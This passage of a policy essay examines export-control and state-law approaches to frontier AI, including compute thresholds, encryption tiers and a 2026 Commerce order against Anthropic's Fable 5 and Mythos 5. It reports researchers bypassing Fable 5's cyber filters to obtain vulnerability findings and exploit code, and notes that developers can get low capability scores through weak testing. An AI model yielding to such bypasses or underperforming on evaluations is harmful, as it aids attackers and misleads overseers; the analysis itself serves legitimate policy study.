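California and New York now attach some legal consequences to these frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, often called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the state doesn't set the thresholds.

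The California attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to comply with its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The ban on false statements does not cover statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced that the state's attorney general could sue large developers that make false statements or fail to submit required reports. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

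The three export cases would have different results under California's approach. Keysight would probably have faced no penalty for its mistake, provided its belief was both sincere and reasonable. The law would readily cover FLIR's statements about a safeguard that didn't exist. RTX might be penalized for its errors if its framework had promised reviews that its staff didn't carry out, but not for reaching a wrong conclusion after a proper review.

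The law's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out most military uplift. It covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, along with cyberattacks and certain serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. The potential harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The definition does not cover help with designing a jam-resistant drone. A false statement about such help might still break general laws against deceiving customers or investors, depending on who relied on it.

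Even where California's law applies, its penalties may be too small to deter a large developer. Suppose a truthful statement would delay a release and cost the developer $50 million. If the fine is at most $1 million per violation, the state would have to prove at least 50 violations to cancel the gain from a false statement, even if it were certain to detect them. The law could be more effective than this calculation implies, because a developer may care more about its reputation and its relations with the government than about the fine.

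Export-style penalties would be larger, but someone would have to decide how to count violations. State charged Keysight with 24 unauthorized exports. If a developer wrongly classified a model and a million foreign customers used it, Commerce's ceiling of $374,474 per export would come to about $374 billion. If the whole release counted as one violation, the ceiling would be trivial. The alternative maximum, twice the value of the transaction, doesn't solve this, because a customer may pay only $20 a month and a developer may give away a model's weights.

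Strict liability would also be harder to justify for uplift than for exports. The State Department could tell Keysight that its software had been a defense article since the company made it. An uplift estimate has no settled answer like that. A careful developer could estimate that a model raises a militia's chance of success by 5 percentage points, when later evidence points to 15. If the law punished every estimate that turned out too low, developers would have reason to run fewer tests to avoid creating evidence against themselves.

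A developer is better placed to answer for the facts it controls, including which tests it ran, what the results were and whether its safeguards worked. False statements about these facts would resemble FLIR's, and officials could prove them false without knowing the true uplift. The law would have to require certain tests, since a developer could otherwise avoid testing. The definition of "specially designed" is a precedent, since it already treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

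## Thresholds a firm can check for itself: encryption and training compute

Officials can most easily disprove a statement about something both sides can count. Commerce has written two tests for software that rely on such a count. One depends on the length of an encryption key. The other, which was in the regulations from January 2025 to November 2026, depended on how much computation a developer had used to train an AI model.

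### The encryption tiers

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. For symmetric encryption, in which sender and recipient share one key, the main encryption entry on the Commerce Control List starts at keys longer than 56 bits. An engineer can find the key length in the product's specifications.

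The 56-bit limit once separated strong encryption from weak. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a 56-bit key in under three days. Ordinary software now uses keys of 128 or 256 bits, so almost all of it exceeds the limit. A product's tier under License Exception ENC now matters more than whether it exceeds the limit.

License Exception ENC lets firms export most encryption products without a license. It covers hardware, software and technology, along with tools for breaking encryption and for digital forensics, according to BIS's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*. It does not cover exports to a few embargoed countries, such as Iran and North Korea. Under BIS's *Part 740*, a firm that uses any license exception thereby certifies that it has met the exception's conditions. The firm therefore makes a statement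 to the government even if it files no application.

The conditions vary with the product:

| Paragraph of the rule | Typical products | Before export | After export |
|---|---|---|---|
| (b)(1) | Ordinary encryption products that the other two paragraphs don't describe | The firm classifies the product itself | An annual report, except for most mass-market products |
| (b)(2) | Network infrastructure, unpublished source code, products customized for governments | A classification request and a 30-day wait, plus a license for some buyers | Sales reports every six months |
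| (b)(3) | Cryptographic toolkits and chips, unusual encryption methods, some forensic tools | A classification request and a 30-day wait for most countries | Sales reports every six months for some products |

Suppose a firm sells a program that uses a 256-bit key to encrypt the case files law firms exchange. The program belongs in (b)(1), so the firm can classify it and start exporting the same day. A foreign distributor can rely on the firm's classification, which BIS allows only for products in (b)(1). This saves work, but if the firm has made a mistake, every distributor that relies on its classification repeats it.

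If the firm adapts the program for a police force in Brazil, the new version moves to (b)(2), which covers products customized for government users, according to BIS's *License Exception ENC*. The firm must then file a classification request. Under BIS's *When a license is required*, it also needs a license for this sale, because the product is customized and the buyer is a government user outside a list of favored countries.

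If the firm sells its encryption code as a toolkit for other programmers, the toolkit belongs in (b)(3). According to an older version of BIS's *License Exception ENC*, the firm may ship to the favored countries as soon as it files the request, and to most others after 30 days. This wait has a fixed limit, unlike the wait for a jurisdiction ruling.

The encryption could be identical in all three products. The firm can measure the key length, but to find the right tier it also has to know who the customer is and what it changed for that customer.

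### Reports and published source code

The annual report for (b)(1) products is a spreadsheet that lists each product's name and model number, manufacturer, classification and type, and whether it contains foreign-made encryption components. The firm sends it by February 1 to BIS and to an encryption coordinator at the National Security Agency. The agency intercepts foreign communications, so it has an interest in the contents. The sales reports for the other tiers also show where certain products went.

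Like a shipping document, the annual report doesn't make the firm's classification official, but it gives officials a specific claim to check against the product. How much this discourages mistakes depends on how often they check. They do examine products in the upper tiers individually.

The rules for source code, the human-readable form of a program, depend on whether the firm publishes it. Unpublished encryption code falls under (b)(2), which requires the classification request and the sales reports. If the firm posts the same code online for anyone to download, it generally falls outside the EAR. If the code uses non-standard encryption, the firm must first email BIS and the coordinator to say where it is posted.

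These rules are much looser than they used to be. Until 1996 the State Department controlled most strong encryption as a munition. President Clinton then moved commercial encryption to Commerce. In 2000 Commerce let firms export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review. A 2010 rule, BIS's *Encryption Export Controls*, revised the submission and reporting requirements and replaced the review with self-classification for most ordinary products. Firms also had to register until BIS dropped that requirement in 2016. In 2021 BIS ended the annual report for most mass-market products and the email notice for published code that uses standard encryption.

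By 2010, Commerce and the NSA had reviewed encryption products individually for more than a decade, so officials had seen many ordinary products before they stopped reviewing every one. They have no comparable experience judging the military uplift of AI models.

### Entry 4E091

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created entry 4E091 for AI model weights. The entry covered models trained with 10^26 or more operations, each a single calculation such as a multiplication.

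BIS used computation as "a reasonable proxy for the performance of an AI model", citing research showing that, for a given model design, more training computation generally goes with better performance. It undertook to consider better measures as they became available. It set the threshold at 10^26 partly because models below that level were already in use around the world, including models from foreign developers, so controls on them would not have worked. Technical experts across the government also expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier. BIS therefore based the threshold on what was already available and a forecast about more capable models, rather than on a measured jump in what models could help people do.

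The entry had three exclusions:

- Weights that someone has published.
- Published weights that a developer has trained further, if the extra training took no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the number needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher.
- Weights of a model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model, which served as a rough baseline.

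A developer needed a license to send controlled weights to any other country. BIS planned to approve most applications for 18 close partners, such as Canada, Japan and Germany, and to deny most of the rest. But companies headquartered in those partner countries could receive weights without a license if they took certain security measures. The rule didn't restrict customers who used a model over the internet without receiving its weights.

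### One model through the entry

Suppose a developer trains a language model with 1 trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common estimate allows six operations per weight for each token:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

The developer then uses another 5 × 10^24 operations to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. This later training also counted under the entry, so the total is 1.25 × 10^26 operations, which is over the threshold.

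The developer hasn't published the weights and didn't start from anyone else's, so the first two exclusions don't apply. The third depends on how much computation it would take to match the best published model. If that figure is 8 × 10^25 operations, the developer's model used more and the entry covers it. The developer would then need a license to send the weights to a Brazilian company's data center, and BIS would probably refuse. The Brazilian company could still use the model over the internet from servers in the United States without a license under this entry.

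Six months later a rival publishes a better model, which would take 1.5 × 10^26 operations to match. The first developer's model has not changed, but its training compute is below that figure, so the entry no longer covers it.

The rival's release also affects firms that build on published models. Suppose another firm had taken an older published model, trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, and trained it for 3 × 10^25 more. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 was over the threshold, and the extra training exceeded the limit, which was then 2 × 10^25. The rival's release raises that limit to 25 percent of the new figure, or 3.75 × 10^25, so the firm's model is excluded too.

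Both firms could count their own operations, but neither could settle on its own how its model compared with the best published model. That comparison depended on benchmark scores, and firms that chose different benchmarks might get different answers. BIS let a firm classifying its own model rely on guidance from the BIS website, or on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. A firm was therefore most likely to need the government's help with the part of the entry that came closest to measuring uplift.

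The rule's text, as reproduced in ETO's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, added a warning sign for cloud companies that supply computing power to help certain foreign customers train a model above the threshold. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but it may not know whether the customer is training one large model or twenty small ones.

### Non-enforcement and repeal

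Firms had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, Commerce announced that it planned to rescind the rule. Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

The formal repeal took another 18 months. On February 26, 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule apparently meant to rescind parts of the framework, then withdrew it in March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported.

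An interim final rule removed 4E091 on November 19, 2026, along with a related provision that extended the control to some weights made abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the entry, so there are no penalties or disputed cases to show how honestly or accurately developers would have classified their own models.

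The same rule also introduced a threshold for computing power. An exporter needs a license for advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data center that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies based in China and certain other places. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the amount as 12 million units of "total processing performance". That equals 2,500 chips rated at 4,800 units each, the rating at which the main chip entry covers a chip on processing performance alone.

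A precise number is easy to check only for whoever holds the records. A data center can easily add up its chips, but the exporter has to find out who the data center's customers are and who owns them. If the data center won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve that warning sign before shipping.

### Why a firm can check these numbers

BIS noted that developers decide before training how much computation to use. The developer in the example could have worked out at the planning stage that its model would exceed 10^26. It could also have estimated the total within a few percent, which is accurate enough unless the model is very close to the threshold.

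An auditor can check the developer's answer using different records. Suppose the developer used 30,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, for a total of 1.2 × 10^19 a second. A main training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would then take 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. If the developer had claimed only 9 × 10^25 operations, the run should have taken about 87 days. Electricity bills, rental invoices and training logs would show the extra month, and a developer that wanted to hide it would have to falsify all of them consistently.

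Encryption is even easier to check, because an auditor can read the program's code or run it to see how it sets up its keys. Key length can't give rise to an argument like Keysight's over whether software is "directly related" to a military test set.

A test of uplift offers much less certainty:

| | Key length | Training compute | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the firm can know | When it designs the product | Before it trains the model | After it tests the finished model |
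| What an auditor can check | The code or the product | Chip records, invoices and logs | Test records, then a repeat of the test |
| Likely disputes | Which tier applies | What counts as training, and how the model compares with published ones | The task, the actor, the baseline and the quality of the test |

The result of a capability test depends on how hard the testers try. They may need to give the model better tools, phrase questions differently or train it on similar problems to find out what it can do. A developer that wants a low score can get one by testing with little effort and reporting the result truthfully. An auditor who read the records would find every number correct, and might have to repeat the test with more effort to discover that the score was too low.

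### Why neither number measures uplift

The law firms' encryption program is on the Commerce Control List, yet it gives a militia no uplift. The militia can download free software that has keys just as long, keeps messages just as secret, and is generally outside the EAR.

The same amount of computation can produce AI models with very different abilities. One developer might use 1.25 × 10^26 operations to train a model on engineering texts and computer code, while another might use as many to train one on video and everyday conversation. The first model would probably be much more useful to someone building a drone that resists jamming, but 4E091 covered both models.

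A small amount of training can also make a model much better at one task. If a firm downloads a published model with 1 trillion weights and trains it on another billion tokens about drone guidance, the extra training takes about 6 × 10^21 operations, or 0.03 percent of the lower retraining limit. The Munitions List might cover the retrained model if the firm built it for a particular weapon, but 4E091 would not have covered it.

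Developers can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives it some of the large model's skills with far less computation. BIS didn't count the work of collecting and curating training data, so a developer could have argued that the large model's answers were training data and left out the computation used to produce them.

The link between computation and capability also weakens with time. BIS acknowledged that developers of closed models had found private methods that got more capability out of the same computation. If better methods halved the computation needed each year, a developer could use 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match a model that had taken 10^26 two years earlier. The new model would be far below the threshold, even though it could do everything that worried officials when they wrote the rule.

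BIS could have lowered the compute threshold, but it would have needed to know how fast training methods were improving, and much of that knowledge is inside the companies. The exclusion for models weaker than the best published one would have raised the effective threshold, which is reasonable because a model adds less once people can download a better one. Better training methods at a closed developer don't justify a higher threshold, because they make its model more capable without improving the models people can download.

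A defender of thresholds can reply that a threshold doesn't have to measure uplift if it only determines who must report. The objections above are strongest against 4E091 because it used a rough number to trigger a severe consequence, with BIS denying most license applications outside the partner countries. In the lowest encryption tier, by comparison, a firm whose product exceeds the limit usually only has to list it in a spreadsheet.

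Suppose developers release 50 models in a year, 5 of which would give a militia substantial help. A compute threshold covers 10 models, including 4 of those 5. An export ban on models above the threshold would block 6 harmless models and let 1 dangerous one through. A reporting requirement would produce 6 needless reports, which would take little work, and would alert officials to 4 dangerous models they might otherwise have missed. Officials still wouldn't learn about the fifth, which could well be a small model trained for a single military task.

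## When the government overrides a developer: the June 2026 letter to Anthropic

A limit such as 10^26 operations will miss some dangerous models, however carefully officials draft it. Commerce can also act without a threshold or list entry by sending an individual firm an "is-informed" letter, which tells the firm that it needs a license for the exports the letter describes. On June 12, 2026, Commerce sent such a letter to Anthropic, which took its two newest models offline for every customer within hours.

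### How an is-informed letter works

Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the letter imposes its requirement immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new rule would normally involve. Suppose the maker of the thermal monocular has classified it correctly and can sell it to a certain foreign distributor without a license. Commerce then sends the firm a letter after learning that the distributor supplies an intelligence service. The firm now needs a license to sell to that distributor, even though its classification is still correct. The requirement doesn't apply to the firm's competitors, who may never hear about the letter.

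Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Public restrictions often followed, so a letter can serve as a stopgap while officials write a rule.

An is-informed letter also needs fewer approvals than a license decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that these letters don't require formal approval from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy (S&P Global, 2026). The Anthropic letter had no interagency review.

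### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations to defend software against attack. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters to block potentially dangerous cybersecurity requests. Before the release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers helped Anthropic look for weaknesses in those safeguards. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release.

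Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's filters. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The finding reached the White House, reportedly through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Kessler would not confirm this and said the government acted on its own evaluation of the risks.

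Accounts of what happened next conflict, and nearly all come from people with a stake in the dispute. Officials and others familiar with the calls told FOX Business that Anthropic had brushed off the government's concerns (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the company refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic said the company never refused to fix anything, and that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked it to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes.

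The letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). A foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the requirement also applied to some of Anthropic's employees in the United States.

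Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that a narrow bypass didn't justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers.

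### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter. It let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a license to its own foreign employees and to organizations named in an annex, including their foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions.

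OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also stops more harmless requests. The company promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, prompt warning of significant bypasses and computing power for government tests. Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" goes further than the executive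 order of June 2, which had asked developers only for voluntary cooperation.

### Whether the bypass gave anyone uplift

Anthropic's main defense was an argument about uplift. It tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify them too. Every model it tried could write the one piece of exploit code. If a foreign intelligence service can already get the same result from Kimi, Fable 5 gives it no uplift on that task.

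The government's case is stronger if the concern was what the bypass might lead to. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities, so its safeguards have to keep the public from using them. Suppose there was a 5 percent chance that someone could extend Amazon's technique to reach those abilities, and that having them would raise an intelligence service's chance of breaking into a power company from 20 to 40 percent. The expected uplift would be 1 percentage point (5 percent of the 20-point increase), even though the test on the reported vulnerabilities showed none. With thousands of possible targets and users, officials could reasonably take that seriously.

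Administration officials and Anthropic disagree about whether the technique had already gone that far. The officials told FOX Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. Commerce released no evidence with its letter that would let an outsider judge which account is right.

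Another reported worry was that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that this account rests on a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised the concern.

Hoefer distinguishes controls based on incremental risk, which is close to uplift, from controls triggered by a sensitive capability even if rival models have it. The case for capability-based controls is that a government can't take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof of uplift may mean acting too late. These controls are also easier to run because officials don't need to know what every adversary can already do.

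It is hard to tell which approach Commerce took. If it was measuring uplift, it needed to answer Anthropic's comparison with other models. If the capability in Amazon's report was enough to justify a letter, Commerce should also have sent one about GPT-5.5. The argument about Fable 5's hidden abilities avoids both problems, but the public heard it mainly from unnamed officials.

### The two legal grounds

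Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, identify two provisions behind the letter. Under section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, Commerce can put an interim control on a technology that is emerging or foundational, if it is essential to the country's security. The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a license for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, will get the item.

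On June 18 four House members from both parties asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires for identifying an emerging technology. Kessler later testified that is-informed letters need no interagency review. That may be right about section 744.22, but it doesn't explain why Commerce could skip the process in section 4817. Commerce could argue that an interim control has to come before that process, because it would otherwise arrive too late to be useful.

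The second ground rests on Section 744.22, which concerns particular countries, yet the letter covered a Canadian programmer in Toronto and a French researcher in Anthropic's offices. The letter also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

The best argument for a worldwide requirement is that a control limited to China would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from Toronto under a false name. The Mayer Brown lawyers accept that the models' reported abilities give the diversion risk a factual basis, but they also say that a worldwide requirement on this ground has no precedent. The evasion argument would apply to almost any online service, and if Commerce could always use it, the list of countries would hardly limit Commerce.

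Both grounds also require an item that export law covers. The government can meet this requirement more easily than critics suggest, because the EAR apply to nearly everything in the United States, whether or not a control-list entry describes it. But Commerce had previously extended controls only to model weights, in an entry it has since repealed, and had never treated the model itself as controlled technology. To count as technology, information must be required for developing, producing or using some other item, and the letter didn't name one.

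### Whether using a model from abroad is an export

Suppose the programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check her code for bugs. Her question goes to a server in the United States, the model runs there, and she gets an answer. Commerce could argue that the export is the weights, the answer or her use of the model.

Rozenshtein argues that the weights are the clearest example of controlled technology, but ordinary customers never receive them. A control on weights alone would have applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who work with them, possibly including people needed to repair the safeguards, without affecting those customers.

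The answer does cross the border, and it could count as an export of technology if it contained information required for a controlled item, such as software for carrying out cyberattacks. A list of bugs in her own program almost certainly wouldn't count. This theory could justify blocking certain answers, but Commerce's letter required a license for the models as a whole.

Commerce's past advice is the main obstacle to treating a foreigner's use of the model as the export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that a company isn't exporting when it lets a foreign customer use software remotely without transferring technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when the Mondaq analysis appeared, and cloud companies had relied on them for years. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology isn't a release unless it reveals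 the technology.

Commerce might answer that heavy use can reveal a model's abilities. In distillation, someone asks a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic says Chinese developers have done this to its models. Harvard Law Review compares distillation with recovering source code from object code, which is possible but laborious, and notes that sharing object code with a foreign person in the United States still isn't a deemed export.

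The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because distillation has apparently worked well enough that foreign developers keep trying it. Even so, the argument applies much better to a customer who sends millions of suspicious questions than to a programmer who asks about one bug.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". Access may be all that matters for military uplift, because a militia that gets good advice on its drone through a website has received the uplift even if the model's weights never leave the United States. Export law was written around transfers, so it can fail to cover the uplift that policymakers care about.

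### The bill and the lawsuit

Congress has considered closing this gap. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*). The bill would let BIS require licenses for remote access to controlled items and penalize violations. A Senate version was still pending when Commerce wrote to Anthropic.

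The bill is evidence that many lawmakers thought Commerce lacked this power, although Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove doubt. Commerce avoided the question in its November 2026 rule on remote computing by controlling shipments of chips, which are plainly exports.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, challenged the order in court. The US company makes software for litigators and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. It sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 and said that losing Fable 5 threatened its survival, as Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reported. It argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and asked the court to cancel the order, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

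Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court had no active restriction to block. Judges can sometimes still decide such a case if the government is likely to do the same thing to the same party again, but that is hard to show. The court may therefore close *Legion LegalTech v. United States* without deciding whether remote access is an export.

### How well the override worked

Commerce's letter arrived three days after Fable 5 became public, and the model was offline that evening. If the bypass had been as serious as officials feared, a procedure as slow as State's old jurisdiction rulings would have been useless. The order could work only because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled, since published weights cannot be recalled.

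The letter was poorly matched to the risk because it restricted access by nationality, while a criminal in the United States could exploit a weak filter as easily as a foreign spy. The license requirement didn't apply to American users, who lost access only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreigners. Anthropic addressed the reported weakness by building a better filter during negotiations over the requirement.

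Anthropic also had no agreed test to pass. When State overruled Keysight, it could cite the Munitions List entry that covered the software, but Anthropic had no comparable entry to read before its release. Kessler said that judging model risks was the job of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is unclear which finding justified the shutdown. Hoefer points out that no published standard links CAISI's findings to particular restrictions.

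Because the government gave no written reasons, other developers couldn't tell whether their own models were at risk of the same treatment. The lack of reasons also made the decision look like retaliation. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the new controls. These facts don't show that Commerce was retaliating, and the quick reversal is some evidence that it wasn't. Written reasons would have made the suspicion easier to test.

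Anthropic also had no promising route of appeal within the department. Even if the appeal rules cover such letters, Kessler would have decided the case as Under Secretary, and to rule for Anthropic he would have had to overrule Lutnick, his superior.

The episode gave other developers a reason to consult the government early. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned in his July testimony that BIS can restrict a model if its developer ignores the voluntary process in the June executive order. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 suggests that a developer may accept restrictions without a letter. But developers have less reason to consult the government if doing so doesn't protect them, and Anthropic had reportedly obtained the government's approval before it released Fable 5.

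### Agreeing on a test and publishing it

Anthropic has since proposed a way to score bypasses and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score would depend on how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The first criterion is essentially uplift over a baseline that includes weaker AI models. Amazon's technique would score low on that criterion, judging by Anthropic's own tests.

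A shared score would have given the government and Anthropic something specific to argue about in June. But the companies drafting it have an interest in low scores, and War on the Rocks warns of a system in which "private, unvalidated corporate claims dictate public outcomes". Officials would therefore need to run the tests themselves.

The Mayer Brown lawyers suggest that once BIS knows which technical features of a model concern it, the agency could publish them in the 0Y521 series. This part of the Commerce Control List temporarily covers items that warrant control but that no ordinary entry describes. Category XXI serves a similar purpose on the Munitions List. The Y stands for the product group, so software goes in 0D521 and technology in 0E521. State and Defense must agree to a new entry, which lapses after a year unless Commerce extends it. In 2020 Commerce used the series for software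 that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite and aerial images.

An entry for models like Fable 5 might cover any model that, with its safeguards off, can write working attacks for more than a stated share of previously unknown vulnerabilities in a test set. Every developer could then test its own model before release, and BIS would have to apply the same threshold to OpenAI as to Anthropic. Commerce could still send a letter first in an emergency and publish the entry afterward, as it has often done with chips.

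The entry would have to say whether good safeguards release a model from control, since that was the whole dispute over Fable 5. It also couldn't make remote use count as an export. If BIS's old advisory opinions are right, the entry would restrict transfers of the weights but leave the programmer in Toronto free to use the model. The one-year limit would at least force officials to reassess the baseline, although the leading model changes several times a year.

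## Why an AI model is harder to classify than a product

A list entry for models like Fable 5 would have to define "model", which can mean the weights, the online service a company builds around them, or the answers people get from it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) traces US controls from advanced chips in October 2022 to the weights of closed models in January 2025, and then to Anthropic's models in June 2026. No control yet explicitly covers the answers, although existing law may already apply to some of them.

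### Weights, service and outputs

Suppose a US developer trains a general-purpose language model and offers it over the internet. The service combines the model's weights, tools such as web search, and filters that block some requests. An engineer working for a militia abroad opens an account and asks for help with the jam-resistant drone, which the militia has a 20 percent chance of building without the model.

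If the developer copies the weights to a data center in Brazil, it has exported them. The weights are probably classified as EAR99, because the "specially designed" and "required" tests mostly don't cover general-purpose models and Commerce has repealed its control list entry for model weights.

The engineer never receives the weights. Under BIS's old advice on remote use, her use of the service isn't an export, so there is nothing to classify, but the June letter put that advice in doubt. Hoefer points out that the rules assume separate transfers of an identifiable item, while a hosted model is continuously available.

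Each answer a model sends to a user could have its own classification. A spelling correction is uncontrolled, but a detailed design for a missile seeker (the part that finds the target) could be technical data under the ITAR. The developer would then need the State Department's permission to send it to almost any foreigner.

| Item | Likely classification | Militia's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
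| Weights, with the filters removed | EAR99 | 30 percent |
| Hosted service, with the filters on | Possibly none, if remote use isn't an export | 22 percent |
| A single answer | Depends on the content | Usually still about 20 percent |

The figures are invented, but the gap between the first two rows illustrates a real problem in judging uplift. The developer could truthfully report an uplift of either 10 or 2 percentage points, depending on which item it judged.

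Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model offered as two services. Commerce first eased its restrictions on Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards but went only to named organizations, so the department was mainly controlling who had access.

Training data is another item to classify. Friling Law warns that a data set may be technical data if it reflects the performance specifications of systems on the Munitions List, because classification depends on content rather than file type. That principle is hard to apply to a model's weights, since nobody can find a radar's specifications by reading through a trillion numbers. The practical way to check for them is to question the model and examine its answers.

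### The argument that answers can be exports

The Law Reform Institute, which works on AI policy and export law, argues in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* for controlling the answers AI models give. Neither the ITAR's definition of technical data nor the EAR's definition of technology depends on whether a person or a machine produced the information. A missile seeker design is equally useful to a foreign weapons program whether it comes from a leaked file or an AI model.

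The institute and an expert who had done jurisdiction analyses for DDTC tested models from four leading US developers. They asked plain questions about several categories of defense articles and did not try to get around the models' safeguards. Each model produced information that would likely qualify as technical data in at least one category.

The test is reasonable evidence that the problem affects more than one company's model. But outsiders can't repeat it, because the institute kept the categories secret to avoid giving anyone a guide to evading the ITAR. The institute also didn't build anything from the answers to check their accuracy.

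The institute calls the test a proof of concept, not a benchmark. A model could have produced controlled information in one category and nothing useful in the rest. The expert was also predicting how officials would classify the answers, and GAO's audit found that officials themselves often disagreed.

But a determined user would go beyond plain questions and try to get past a model's safeguards. In research the article cites, professional testers succeeded more than 70 percent of the time.

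Developers can reply that they train their models largely on public material, which both regimes exclude from control. The institute gives three reasons why this defense may fail:

- A model can combine scattered facts, or reason beyond them, to produce information that nobody has published.
- The ITAR recognize only certain routes into the public domain, such as bookstores, libraries and some university research. The EAR accept more, including public websites.
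- An answer written for one user is not published merely because the public can use the model.

The first reason is the most relevant to uplift, since an engineer may be stuck because the facts she needs are scattered. It is also the hardest to apply. A firm knows who drew a blueprint and who has seen it, but a developer would have to search the published literature to check whether a model's answer contained new information, and finding no match wouldn't prove that it did.

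### Who exported the answer

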